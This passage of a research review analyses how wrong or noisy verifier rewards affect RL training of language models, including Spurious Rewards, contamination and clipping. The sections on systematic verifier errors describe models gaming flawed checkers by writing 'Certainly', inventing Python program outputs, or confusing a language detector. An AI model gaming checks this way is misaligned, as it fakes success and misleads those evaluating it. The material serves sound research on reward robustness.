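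### Whether more rollouts make up for noise

If noise only slows learning, more computation should compensate for it. Mitsuhashi, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR* by training Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters on GSM8K. They flipped each rollout's reward independently, using every combination of false positive and false negative rates from 0 to 50% in steps of 10 percentage points, with 8, 16 or 32 rollouts per question. They ran each of the 108 resulting settings once per model, for one pass through the data.

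To summarise the runs they fitted a formula to the final accuracy. For the 1.5B model, with r for the number of rollouts, it is

accuracy = 0.508 + 0.0344·log₂ r + 0.565·FPR + 0.577·FNR − 0.936·FPR² − 1.052·FNR² − 1.978·FPR·FNR

Each doubling of the rollouts thus adds 3.4 percentage points, or 6.2 for the 0.5B model. Substituting the error rates into the two fitted formulas gives the following changes relative to a perfect verifier, at any fixed number of rollouts.

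| False positive rate | False negative rate | J | Change for 0.5B, points | Change for 1.5B, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0 | 0.7 | −6.1 | +8.5 |
| 0 | 30% | 0.7 | −2.1 | +7.8 |
| 50% | 0 | 0.5 | −14.1 | +4.9 |
| 0 | 50% | 0.5 | −9.7 | +2.6 |
| 30% | 30% | 0.4 | −16.6 | −1.4 |
| 40% | 40% | 0.2 | −29.9 | −17.8 |
| 50% | 50% | 0.0 | −47.0 | −42.1 |

The gains for the 1.5B model are probably an artefact of the formula. Accuracy falls steeply only when both error rates are high, and a quadratic curve fitted to such a fall tends to rise before it. Mitsuhashi and colleagues suggest that a moderate rate of false positives may act as a useful disturbance, but they warn against relying on the predicted optimum near 30%. In their charts, measured accuracy is higher at lower error rates. The formula for the smaller model gives an impossible accuracy of about −7% with eight rollouts and J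 = 0.

One regularity in the 1.5B formula is more informative. The coefficients of the two error rates are almost equal, and the three quadratic terms nearly form a perfect square. The effect of noise is therefore close to

0.57·(1 − J) − 0.99·(1 − J)²

which depends on J alone. At this model size, it made little difference whether a given J came from false positives or false negatives.

That weakens the paper's conclusion that false negatives do more harm than false positives. For the 1.5B model, the fitted difference is 0.7 points at an error rate of 30% and 2.3 points at 50%, which is small for a formula fitted to single runs. For the 0.5B model, false positives do more harm, by about four points at both rates. A second fit, which uses each run's best score, also shows false positives doing more harm to the 0.5B model, but by a narrower margin.

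The crossover at p = 1/2 can account for this pattern, since false positives should do more harm only while a model is usually wrong. With clean rewards, the 0.5B model reached a fitted accuracy of 40% with eight rollouts and 53% with 32, so it was wrong at least half the time for most of its training. The 1.5B model finished at 61 to 68%, but its starting accuracy is less certain. The *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* gives 68.5% on GSM8K for this model and 41.6% for the 0.5B model. *How Low Can You Go* (2026) measured 56.3% when the 1.5B model always chose its most likely next token, but only 22.6% when it sampled its answers. Reinforcement learning also samples, so the lowest figure may be closest to the conditions at the start of training. The 1.5B model's accuracy would then have been below one half for part of the run and above it for the rest, which fits the nearly equal effects. Each setting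 was run only once, so this agreement is suggestive at best.

Mitsuhashi and colleagues conclude that more computation cannot close the accuracy gap between clean and noisy training. Their formula cannot establish this, because it has no term combining rollouts with error rates and therefore gives the same gap at 8 rollouts as at 32. The measured accuracies are better evidence, since they still differ between clean and noisy runs at 32 rollouts. In additional runs with equal error rates and between 4 and 64 rollouts, noisy training sometimes caught up with clean training that used far less computation. The 1.5B model did better with 64 rollouts and 30% flips than with 4 rollouts and clean rewards, and the same was true of the 0.5B model with 40% flips.

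None of this contradicts the equation for p. The runs used a KL penalty, and in the theory, noise also lowers final accuracy when there is such a penalty. Extra rollouts make each update more reliable but don't add updates, whereas "rate, not fate" concerns what happens after more updates. Mitsuhashi and colleagues stopped after one pass because the training reward had levelled off well before the end. The penalty could have caused that plateau, but confirming this would require runs without it.

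### Errors that recur on the same kind of answer

Unlike random flips, the errors of real verifiers depend on what the model wrote. In another experiment, on open-ended questions, Lv and colleagues replaced the checker with reward models, which are trained to score answers. Qwen2.5-7B did about as well with a 75% accurate reward model as with an 85% accurate one, but much worse with a 65% accurate one. On balanced data, 65% accuracy corresponds to J = 0.3, which is higher than the J = 0.2 that the same model had tolerated in mathematics. The weakest reward model also gave many scores close to 0.5, so it differed from the others in more than its accuracy. Plesner and colleagues replaced the unit tests with a language model that predicted the test results. The best score was 0.871 with a 30-billion-parameter verifier and 0.704 with a 4-billion-parameter one, compared with 0.900 with the real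 tests.

Egashira and colleagues isolated the effect of such patterns in an experiment on adding long decimal numbers. Because a program can compute every sum, they could build faults into the verifier and still measure true accuracy throughout. They call an error systematic if it depends on the question and the output, not just on whether the answer is correct. Their systematic verifiers followed simple rules, such as accepting any output that contains the word "Certainly". The table gives pass@1 on 500 new sums after training.

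| Fault in the verifier | Qwen3-1.7B-Base | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts 20% of wrong answers at random | 84.0% | 89.7% |
| Accepts 50% of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects 20% of correct answers at random | 85.3% | 89.2% |
| Rejects 50% of correct answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects every answer with a displayed formula | 85.2% | 93.0% |
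| Rejects every answer without a displayed formula | 85.1% | 84.6% |
| Accepts answers that are off by less than 10% | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts answers that are off by less than 100% | 66.9% | 50.8% |
| Accepts any output with "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any output with "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Systematic false negatives did about as much damage as random noise, because the models learned to avoid whatever the verifier rejected. In an extreme case, the verifier rejected every answer in English, so at first almost no correct answer earned a reward. Qwen switched to Chinese and then improved at the sums. OLMo kept writing English but inserted repetitive words that confused the language detector. Models can avoid rejection in this way only if there is another way to express the correct answer. Egashira and colleagues note that if a verifier rejects everything in a subject, the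 model gets no useful signal there.

With systematic false positives, the models learned to trigger the verifier's error. When the verifier accepted approximate sums, nearly every wrong answer earned a reward by about step 50. Rewards within a group then no longer differed, and progress stopped, which Egashira and colleagues call a plateau. Training also plateaued when the verifier rewarded the word "Certainly", since the model opened with that word and then mostly worked through the sum as before.

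The word "python" caused a collapse. The models wrote a short program and made up its output, instead of just adding the word to a normal solution. In one example, the model reported an output of −33.0534 when the correct result was 79.637. Training reinforced this habit along with the word, and the habit replaced the arithmetic. The plateaus and the collapse also appeared in repeats with three random seeds and in a run with the larger OLMo3-32B.

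### What decided between a plateau and a collapse

To find out why some triggers are so much worse than others, Egashira and colleagues defined the conditional advantage of a trigger t:

C(t) = the average of A* over all outputs that contain t

Here A* is the advantage an output would get from a perfect verifier. C(t) is positive if outputs with the trigger are correct more often than the others, and negative if they are correct less often. They then trained OLMo on 51 different verifiers, each of which accepted any output containing a particular three-word phrase. The untrained model already used each phrase in 5 to 15% of its outputs. Four of the phrases show the pattern.

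| Phrase | Share of outputs before training | Conditional advantage | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 68% |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 72% |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |

Phrases with a positive conditional advantage spread along with correct solutions and led to plateaus. For phrases with a negative conditional advantage, the outcome depended on how often the phrase appeared at the start of training. The model stopped using "let me verify" and learned to add almost as well as with a perfect verifier. With "reason step by", a phrase from the prompt's instructions, the model ended up repeating the prompt and giving no answer.

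The last run's failure could not have been predicted from J. The verifier accepted every correct answer, and before training the phrase can have appeared in at most about 16% of the wrong ones, so J was at least 0.84. OLMo still reached 87.4% with a verifier that accepted half of all wrong answers at random, which had a J of only 0.5. J can never be negative when a verifier's only errors are false positives, so the equation for p never predicts a decline in accuracy for such a verifier. But accuracy fell almost to zero in several of these runs.

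The equation fails here because it assumes that all wrong answers have the same chance of a reward. The version of the theory with several reasoning modes could fix this, although Rad and colleagues do not apply it to triggers. The training algorithm treats a wrong mode that always earns a reward the same as a correct one. A trigger can therefore displace the correct solutions if it is frequent enough at the start, while a rarer one is displaced by them.

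Two variations confirm that the overall error rate is a poor guide to the damage. Egashira and colleagues halved the range of answers accepted by the verifier that allowed approximate sums, keeping only those above the true value or only those below it. These verifiers made fewer errors at the start, but the models did worse, especially OLMo. A likely reason is that the verifiers rewarded consistent overestimates or underestimates.

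In the other variation, the trigger worked only some of the time. When "python" earned a reward in 80% of cases, learning was much slower but no longer collapsed completely. Qwen got worse at first, then began to recover after about 100 steps. At 50%, both models learned almost normally. Correct answers always earned a reward in these runs, so answering correctly became the better strategy as soon as the trigger was unreliable. A trigger also has no effect if the model never produces it. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, already trained to follow instructions, never wrote "python" during training and learned as if the verifier were perfect.

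Occasional access to a perfect verifier helped with plateaus but much less with collapses. When one step in ten used correct rewards, learning was delayed but no longer plateaued. With the trigger "python", models still collapsed at that rate, and preventing the collapse required correct rewards on every second step. Even then, the models usually kept the trigger and learned to combine it with correct reasoning.

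### From repeated errors to wrong labels

For random flips, the best-supported part of "rate, not fate" is that the sign of J matters. Qwen models improved at J = 0.2 and stopped learning at J = 0, though Llama-3.1-8B is an unexplained exception. The claim that noise leaves the final accuracy unchanged has weaker support. Without a KL penalty, Qwen2.5-7B remained 3.8 points below its clean score at 40% flips, and OLMo remained 13.5 points below after random rejection of half its correct answers. The experiments do not show whether more training would have closed these gaps. The claim is wrong for errors that a model can learn to trigger, even when J is high at the start.

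Like the triggers, a wrong label gives the same output the same undeserved reward every time, which is what made the triggers harmful. In the earlier example with eight rollouts, the wrong label 15 made the verifier reject every correct rollout and accept half of the wrong ones, so J on that question was 1 − 0.5 − 1 = −0.5. As the model learns to answer 15, more of its wrong rollouts match the label, and J moves towards −1. With random flips, J stays the same however the model changes. The label 31, which no rollout matched, gives J = 0 as long as the model never produces it, much as "python" had no effect on the model that never wrote it.

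Inverting the rewards for a whole question misjudges every rollout, as a wrong label does, but it does not teach the model any particular mistake, because it rewards 15, 9 and 20 equally, which no single reference answer would do. Lv and colleagues trained for 150 steps of 128 questions, which cover at most 19,200 of the 57,000 problems, so the model probably saw no question twice. Mitsuhashi and colleagues limited training to one pass, as did Egashira and colleagues. None of the three experiments therefore measured the effect of training on the same wrong label repeatedly.

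Wrong labels also differ from triggers because a model can use "Certainly" on every question, whereas answering 15 earns a reward only where the label is 15. Gupta and Joshi therefore put wrong labels in a separate category of systematic errors, which a model cannot exploit at will and which lower accuracy gradually instead of causing a collapse. But if many wrong labels result from the same mistake, such as forgetting a second solution or dropping a minus sign, a model that learns the mistake on one question would earn rewards for it on the others, and the mistake could work much like a trigger.

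## Training on wrong answers alone: the 2025 experiment in which scores still rose

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model specialised in mathematics, only on questions whose labels they took to be wrong. Its accuracy on MATH-500 rose by 24.1 percentage points, compared with 29.1 when it was trained on correct labels. This result and the small loss that Lv and colleagues found when 40% of labels were flipped at random led to what Zhu and Kang call the noise robustness hypothesis, the view that RLVR works almost as well with bad labels as with good ones.

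### Wrong labels from the model's own answers

Shao and colleagues had the untrained model answer each DeepScaleR question many times and took its most common final answer as the majority answer. They kept the questions where the majority answer disagreed with the key, and used the majority answer as the label. The model had therefore already produced every wrong label, usually more often than the right answer. Yang and colleagues call such labels active wrong labels.

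When such a label is actually wrong, J is negative, so under Rad and colleagues' theory the model should get worse on that question. The theory makes no prediction about the held-out MATH-500 questions.

For comparison, Shao and colleagues trained the same model with four other rewards:

- correct labels;
- majority answers as labels for all questions, whether right or wrong;
- a format reward for any answer with something in a box;
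- a random reward, which each rollout received with a probability of one half.

All runs used GRPO with 16 rollouts per question and no KL penalty. The untrained model scored 49.4%.

| Reward | MATH-500 after 150 steps | MATH-500 after 300 steps | Gain after 300 steps, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct labels | 78.2% | 78.5% | +29.1 |
| Majority answers | 76.4% | 76.5% | +27.1 |
| Wrong labels only | 73.6% | 73.5% | +24.1 |
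| Random | 65.0% | 70.8% | +21.4 |
| Format | 71.4% | 63.2% | +13.8 |

Comparing the runs with correct and wrong labels does not fully isolate the effect of the labels, because the runs also used different questions. The run with wrong labels used only questions that the model tended to get wrong.

### Other model families

Shao and colleagues repeated the experiment on eight more models. The general-purpose models Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-1.5B also improved with wrong labels, though random rewards did not reliably help them. Models outside the Qwen family mostly did not show these gains. Two versions of OLMo2-7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, stayed roughly flat or got worse with wrong labels, random rewards or format rewards, and improved clearly only with correct labels. Llama models also mostly stayed flat or declined.

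*Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reproduced the contrast. Random rewards and wrong majority answers noticeably raised the MATH-500 score of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, but did little for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and eventually made it worse. The finding is therefore well supported for one model family, though its cause is disputed.

### Learning to present an answer

Shao and colleagues point out that even wrong labels reward rollouts for finishing and putting the answer where the checker looks for it, because a rollout can't match any label otherwise. They add that many wrong labels are close to the true value, so training on them may reinforce mostly sound reasoning.

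Under the default prompt, the checker could read only 78.9% of the untrained model's answers, so the model had a lot of room to improve its formatting. If the unreadable answers had been readable and correct as often as the others, the model would have scored 62.6%, close to the 63.2% it reached after 300 steps of format reward. But the format run had scored 71.4% after 150 steps. Wrong labels beat the format reward by 2.2 points at that stage and by 10.3 after 300 steps, and much of the later gap came from the format run's decline.

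The share of readable answers doesn't fully explain the model's score, which also varied widely with the wording of the prompt. Shao and colleagues tested five prompts on the untrained model. One with detailed formatting instructions made 93.1% of answers readable and gave a score of 61.6%. A passage of meaningless "Lorem ipsum" text made only 84.1% readable but gave the highest score, 68.8%. Compared with that highest score, training with correct labels added 9.7 points, wrong labels 4.7 and random rewards 2.0. This comparison is rough because the trained models answered under the default prompt, but it reduces the benefit of wrong labels from about five sixths of the benefit of correct ones to about half.

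Wu and colleagues traced part of the problem to the chat template, the fixed text that marks the turns of a conversation. The base model had not learned to use the template and scored much better without it. Most of the apparent gain from reinforcement learning only brought the model back to that level. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu raised the same objection to several papers on reinforcement learning, including *Spurious Rewards*, after comparing their starting scores with official or standardised evaluations. They argue that a trained model should at least outscore the untrained model prompted with a few worked examples. An experiment therefore needs a well-prompted base model and a run with format rewards to control for presentation.

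### Reasoning in code

Qwen2.5-Math-7B often writes Python in the middle of a solution, although it has no means of running it. Asked for the distance between two points, for example, it wrote a short program, supplied the program's output itself as 10.816653826391969, and correctly answered 3√13. Shao and colleagues call this code reasoning. Before training it appeared in 65.0% of the model's answers to MATH-500. Those answers were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for the others. (One table in the paper gives 35.0% for the others, but that figure does not fit the overall score of 49.4%.)

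Training with wrong labels, random rewards or format rewards raised the share of answers containing code to around 90% or more. With wrong labels, the model switched from prose to code on 129 of the 500 test questions, and its accuracy on them rose from 22.5% to 77.5%. Of the 121 additional correct answers, 71 were on these questions.

To test whether code caused the improvement, Shao and colleagues forced untrained models to begin with the sentence "Let's solve this using Python."

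| Model | Normal prompt | Forced to start with Python |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 49.4% | 64.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 36.2% | 60.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 41.6% | 22.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 36.8% | 15.2% |
| OLMo2-7B | 9.0% | 7.8% |

A single sentence thus raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score by 15 points without any training. Rewarding every answer that contained the word "python" also improved the Qwen2.5-Math models. The same trigger word led to a collapse in Egashira and colleagues' experiments, probably because code correlated with correct answers in Qwen2.5-Math but not in their models.

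The use of code cannot fully explain why training on wrong labels raised scores. When Shao and colleagues withheld the reward from any answer containing "python", the format reward no longer helped Qwen2.5-Math-7B, but wrong labels raised its MATH-500 score as much as before. The gain from wrong labels shrank on harder competition problems but did not disappear. Other habits must have contributed, and one candidate is repetition. The Qwen2.5-Math models are prone to it, and rewarding answers in which no string occurred more than ten times also improved them.

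Qwen2.5-7B used code in 92.2% of its answers but did better without it, and training on wrong labels made it use code less. Wrong labels therefore pushed two models in opposite directions, each towards the method that worked better for it. This would make sense if a sound method reaches a plausible wrong answer more often than a poor method does. A model that lacks the habit being studied is the natural control, which is why Shao and colleagues urge researchers to test new rewards on several model families.

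### Clipping under random rewards

Random rewards are harder to explain. They have J = 0, so without clipping the average update would be zero.

Shao and colleagues derive what clipping changes. As before, w is the ratio of a token's new probability to its old one, and clipping cancels positive advantages above 1 + ε and negative ones below 1 − ε. Let μ be the average of the advantage with all negative values replaced by zero. Since advantages average zero, the negative ones contribute −μ. The average push on the token is then

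+μ·∇w if w < 1 − ε

0 if w lies between 1 − ε and 1 + ε

−μ·∇w if w > 1 + ε

where ∇w is the direction in which the model's parameters must change to make the token more likely. Clipping thus pulls a token back whenever its probability has moved too far. But the pull is lopsided for likely tokens. With ε = 0.2, a token that starts at a probability of 0.85 would have to exceed 1.02 before anything pulled it down, which is impossible. A token that starts at 0.02 meets resistance at 0.024. Shao and colleagues conclude that random rewards strengthen whatever the model already tends to do, which for Qwen2.5-Math is reasoning in code.

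In the runs with clipping, the model wrote code more often and accuracy rose by about 21 points. Without clipping, accuracy did not rise reliably, though results varied so much between random seeds that some runs still improved. Two of the three ways of avoiding clipping also cut the number of updates to an eighth, which makes those runs a weaker comparison.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, obtained nearly the opposite result with the same model, dataset and learning rate. Their model often improved without clipping and sometimes declined with it. They also found that clipping affected at most 0.2% of tokens, and calculated that the unclipped part of the update was at least 17 times as large as the correction from clipping. The conflicting training runs are stronger evidence against the clipping explanation than this ratio, which compares only absolute sizes.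 Under random rewards the unclipped part averages out, while a small correction that always points the same way can add up.

Chen and colleagues found that under random rewards a model's output became more uniform with clipping and more varied without it, and accuracy could rise in either case. Park, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning*, observed the same loss of variety in models from three families. Since clipping affects all three, it can explain the gains of Qwen models only in combination with something particular to Qwen. It also explains little about wrong labels, which reward some answers consistently and so can change the model without clipping. Repeating a run without clipping, over several seeds and with the same number of updates, would isolate its contribution.

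### Test questions seen in pretraining

Qwen's memory of the test questions could explain why its scores rose. Wu and colleagues gave models the first 60% of each MATH-500 question and let them continue. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest of the question word for word in 54.6% of cases and gave the right answer in 53.6%, although it had not seen the full question. For Llama-3.1-8B, the figures were 3.8% and 2.4%. On LiveMathBench, a newer set of questions, Qwen's figures fell to 0% and 2%. MATH-500 was evidently in Qwen's pretraining data, so a reward could raise the model's score just by making it more likely to recall what it had memorized.

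To rule out contamination, the presence of test questions in the training data, Wu and colleagues generated new arithmetic problems with five or ten steps and trained on 700 of each kind. With correct rewards, Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved steadily and surpassed the best of 16 attempts by the untrained model. Random rewards and wrong majority answers produced small, unstable gains on five-step problems, and these gains faded on ten-step problems. They conclude that contamination is the main cause of the gains on MATH-500.

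However, the experiment changed more than contamination. Long arithmetic is a different task from competition mathematics, and the correct reward gave partial credit for answers near the true value because exact matches were too rare to learn from. A less drastic change of test gave a similar result. The AIME 2025 competition took place after the release of all the models in *Spurious Rewards*. On AIME 2024, wrong labels and random rewards each added 10.2 points to Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score, compared with 15.3 for correct labels. On AIME 2025, the rewards other than correct labels changed the score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points, and correct labels had a clear advantage. Each competition has only 30 questions, so small differences mean little.

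If the model had memorised the answers, its initial score of 49.4% is surprisingly low. In *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, Yan, Li and colleagues (2026) argue that training on spurious rewards switches the model from reasoning to recall. They measured perplexity, which is low when a text is predictable to a model. As training on wrong labels went on, the MATH-500 answers became more predictable to Qwen2.5-Math-7B, while the full text of question and answer became less predictable. For Llama and OLMo, both became less predictable. The researchers also copied internal activations from a trained Qwen model into the untrained one and recovered many of the newly correct answers. They could raise or lower the gain on contaminated tests by strengthening or weakening certain neurons in the middle layers.

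These experiments show where the model changed, but do not prove that the change is recall. Yan and colleagues counted a question as memorised if the model got it wrong before training and right afterwards, but a question the model had learned to solve would also fit that definition. On LiveMathBench, where they rule out memory, the model still improved slightly, and it improved on the same questions whether the rewards were correct, wrong or random. They attribute this improvement to better-organised answers.

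Chen and colleagues object that contamination is neither necessary nor sufficient for random rewards to raise scores. In their runs, random rewards helped Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B little, although it is probably contaminated too. With random rewards and no clipping, a Llama model previously trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs rose from 65.6% to 76.6% on MATH-500 within 100 steps, before training became unstable. But they acknowledge signs of contamination in both the original Llama and DeepSeek-R1, so this model is a poor test of whether contamination is necessary.

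The paper's own explanation is that stronger models suffer less from random rewards. If n of G rollouts are correct, clean rewards give the correct ones a total of n(G − n)/G above the group average. Random rewards reduce that total by an amount that averages n(G − n)/G and has a variance of n(G − n)/(4G). For 16 rollouts, the variance is 1 when 8 are correct and 0.44 when 14 are, so a strong model gets a steadier signal. But the average reduction cancels the clean total, so the calculation explains why a strong model might be stable but not why it should improve. The variance is also 0.44 when only 2 rollouts are correct, so by this measure a weak model's signal can be just as steady.

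Gupta and Joshi consider the cause still open, because these studies used different prompts, clipping settings and models.

### From rising scores to tolerance of bad labels

None of the four explanations requires the model to learn mathematics from wrong answers. Shao and colleagues drew a conclusion about models and benchmarks, not about labels. In the 2026 revision of *Spurious Rewards*, they write that large gains from random rewards on Qwen models "do not reflect genuine capability improvements". The conference version recommends runs with spurious rewards as a standard control.

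The coin-toss control undermines the inference that label quality matters little. If random rewards bring a model within eight points of its score with correct labels, the test can show little difference between good and bad labels. The five-point gap between correct and wrong labels is then large, at about two thirds of that range. A fair test of tolerance for wrong labels would train on the same questions with right and wrong labels, include models without Qwen's habits, and score the models on questions written after their release. It would also need labels that are actually wrong. Zhu and Kang later found that at least 16% of the "incorrect" labels in this experiment were correct.

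## The experiment repeated with re-checked wrong answers, and the loss at each noise share

Zhu and Kang drew 20 of the labels that *Spurious Rewards* had counted as incorrect and found that eight of them were correct. They then removed every correct label they could find from the set and trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B again. Trained on the remaining wrong labels, the model finished 8 to 10 percentage points below the same model trained on correct labels and did no better than with a format reward.

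### Finding the correct labels

The original set of wrong answers could include correct majority answers if the checking program failed to recognize an equivalent form, or if the answer key listed only one of several valid answers.

To catch both problems, Zhu and Kang gave GPT-5 Pro each question without its stored answer and asked for every distinct correct answer. Math-Verify, a rule-based checker, compared the supposedly wrong label with this list. GPT-5 then judged whether the label was mathematically equivalent to any answer on the list, and people checked samples of the results. Because GPT-5 Pro worked from the question alone, the procedure could also catch cases where the stored answer was wrong and the model's majority answer was right.

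The GPT-5 judge had lenient instructions. It was supposed to accept 11 when the correct answer was 11 in base 6, and "Yes" when the question was whether a certain fraction exists and the key gave the fraction itself, 28/52. Erring toward leniency is safer here because, although it may throw out some wrong labels, the ones that remain are more certain to be wrong.

The procedure removed 16.4% of the questions, about 2,500 of 15,300, and left 12,769. The first spot check had found a much higher share of correct labels, eight of 20 (40%). If the true share were 16.4%, a random sample of 20 would contain eight or more correct labels only about 1% of the time. Either the sample was unrepresentative or some correct labels are still in the cleaned set. Any that remain would make the measured damage too small.

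### The loss when every label is wrong

Zhu and Kang trained with GRPO, using 16 rollouts per question and no KL penalty. Each step covered 64 questions, so one pass through the data took about 200 steps, and every run lasted three passes. They tested the models with greedy decoding, in which the model always picks its most likely next token. The five tests were MATH-500 and two years each of the AIME and the AMC, an easier school competition that leads up to the AIME.

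Training used each batch of rollouts for only one update, so the ratio w was 1 and clipping changed nothing. The clipping effect that Shao and colleagues proposed as a source of gains therefore cannot have contributed to the results.

The paper twice reports the loss when all labels are wrong, in the main comparison and at the end of the curve showing loss by noise share. The two values differ slightly.

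| Test | Loss in the main comparison, points | Loss at the end of the curve, points |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 9.0 | 8.6 |
| AIME 2024 and 2025 | 10.0 | 11.4 |
| AMC 2023 and 2024 | 8.5 | 8.9 |
| Average, counting each of the five tests once | 9.2 | 9.8 |

The MATH-500 result is the most reliable. With 500 questions and scores around 75%, the standard error of the difference between two models, due to chance in the choice of questions, is at most about 2.7 points, and the 9.0-point loss is more than three times that. The two AIME exams together have only 60 questions, so each question counts for 1.7 points and the 10.0-point loss amounts to six questions. If the model with correct labels solved eight questions that the other missed, and missed two that the other solved, chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about one time in nine. The other AIME loss, 11.4 points, is not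 a whole number of questions, so it must be an average over several checkpoints or runs.

Zhu and Kang plot confidence intervals around their accuracy curves. These appear to account for the limited number of test questions but not for the variation between training runs, which was large in some of the earlier experiments with this model.

Gupta and Joshi warn that contamination could distort every result for this model on MATH-500 and AIME 2024. It probably did not cause the gap here, because both runs began from the same contaminated model. If models gain from bad rewards partly by recalling test questions, as Wu and colleagues argue, contamination would raise the scores of the run with wrong labels and narrow the gap. The loss was also about as large on the AIME and AMC, and the later of the two years of those tests came after the model's release.

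Zhu and Kang's results differ most from those of *Spurious Rewards* in the comparison between wrong labels and the format reward. In *Spurious Rewards*, the format run declined late in training and finished well behind the run trained on wrong labels. In Zhu and Kang's experiment, the format run levelled off early and held its score, and the wrong-label run did not beat it. *Noisy Data Breaks RLVR* (2026), a summary of the work by Bridgewater AIA Labs, the AI group of an investment firm, reports a lower average for wrong labels than for the format reward.

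Wrong labels hardly beat the untrained model either. Zhu and Kang describe the two as comparable on MATH-500 with a single attempt per question, so correct labels must have added only about nine points there, compared with 29.1 in *Spurious Rewards*. That is close to the 9.7 points that remained in the earlier experiment once the untrained model had its best prompt. Zhu and Kang's setup most likely suited the untrained model better, which left less room for improvements in presentation.

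Another control used random integers as labels, and accuracy fell far below that of the untrained model. A label that no rollout matches gives no update, but a random integer will sometimes match by accident. In a group of 16, a lone match has an advantage of +3.87 and each of the other rollouts has −0.26, so training strongly reinforces the accidental match. Optimisers such as Adam also rescale small gradients, so even rare matches can move the model by full-sized steps. These two effects may be enough to explain the collapse, though the experiment did not isolate the cause. Shao and colleagues' coin-toss rewards, by contrast, did not favour any particular answer.

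### Whether 16% correct labels explain the earlier gains

Bridgewater AIA Labs attributes the good results in *Spurious Rewards* to correct labels hidden among the wrong ones and says performance collapsed without them, but the numbers support only a weaker claim.

The earlier gain did not depend on correct labels, because the coin-toss and format rewards in the same experiment also raised the score without using any labels.

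Correct labels hidden among the wrong ones probably explain only part of why the gap between wrong and correct labels on MATH-500 was 5.0 points in the original experiment but 9.0 with re-checked labels. The original wrong-label set had 16.4% correct labels, so its noise share was 83.6%. If the loss grows in proportion to the noise share, it would be about 7.5 points at that share, and the hidden labels would account for 1.5 of the 4.0 points between the two results. The rest would have to come from chance or from other changes between the experiments, such as the choice of questions for the clean run, the number of updates per batch and the length of training.

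Training separately on the original and cleaned sets, with identical settings, would answer the question directly. Zhu and Kang have released their data, model checkpoints and scripts, so other researchers can run this comparison.

### The curve by noise share

Zhu and Kang also mixed correct and wrong labels in different proportions. They report that average accuracy fell steadily as the share of wrong labels rose. The loss was measurable at shares of 20 to 30%, and they found no threshold below which noise is safe.

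| Noise share | Average loss compared with correct labels, points | Loss on a straight line from 0 to 9.8, points |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| 50% | 3.1 to 7.3 | 4.9 |
| 100% | 9.8 | 9.8 |

The range of losses at 50% noise covers different algorithms and tests. It comes from five modified versions of GRPO, which performed about as well as the ordinary version.

These figures fit a straight line, with accuracy falling roughly one point for every ten percentage points of noise. The first ten lowered accuracy by 1.5 points, and each further ten lowered it by 0.9 points on average. The difference of about half a point is well within the uncertainty, so it is weak evidence that the decline starts more steeply. The 1.5-point loss at 10% noise could also be chance if taken alone, but accuracy kept falling as the share rose, which is stronger evidence that low noise shares do harm.

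When half the labels are wrong, training already loses much of the benefit of having labels. Bridgewater AIA Labs reports that at this noise share, the modified algorithms did no better on the AIME and AMC than training with a format reward. A loss of about five points is large by that standard.

The sizes of the losses do not clearly support Gupta and Joshi's view that the type of noise explains the conflict with the more reassuring experiments. Qwen2.5-7B lost 3.8 points on MATH-500 when Lv and colleagues inverted the rewards on 40% of questions. If the loss grows linearly with the share of wrong labels, Zhu and Kang's model would lose about 3.5 points on the same test at 40%. The models and algorithms differ, so the match may be a coincidence, but part of the dispute seems to be over whether to call training robust or the noise destructive when the loss is that size. The effects of the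 two kinds of noise diverge at higher shares. Training failed completely when rewards were inverted on 50% of questions, while training with 50% wrong labels kept about half the advantage that correct labels have over entirely wrong ones.

### A second measurement with milder results

Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, measured how the share of wrong labels affects several models. For most experiments they chose 2,048 questions per model that the model solved in 1 to 15 of 16 attempts. They then had the model answer some of these questions 96 times each and replaced each reference answer with the model's most frequent wrong answer.

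Most models scored close to their clean results at noise shares up to 30%. Qwen models kept their gains in mathematics and science at shares up to 70%, and some improved even when almost all the labels were wrong. Llama models in both subjects and Qwen models on graph puzzles got worse at shares of 50% and above.

These findings conflict less than they seem to, because "keeping the gains" means keeping the improvement over the untrained model. On Zhu and Kang's line, the loss is about three points at a noise share of 30% and about seven at 70%. In one of Rahman and colleagues' clean runs, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B gained 29.7 points on MATH-500 from eight training questions. Losing seven points would leave most of such a gain, but much of that gain may be better presentation, which models also learn from wrong labels.

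The wrong labels also differed. Rahman and colleagues relied on Math-Verify to decide which answers were wrong, so some of their wrong labels may be correct too. Their choice of questions partly guards against this, because a question was excluded if the model failed all 16 attempts, which will usually happen when the key is wrong or in a form that the checker cannot match. Questions whose key lists only one of two valid answers can still remain. Their labels were the model's most frequent wrong answers, which were often less common than the correct answer, while Zhu and Kang's labels were the model's most common answers overall.

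Finally, Rahman and colleagues used a small KL penalty and a learning rate one fifth of Zhu and Kang's. Both limit how far the model can move towards wrong answers. The number of passes cannot explain their milder results, since their runs went through the 2,048 questions more than 15 times.

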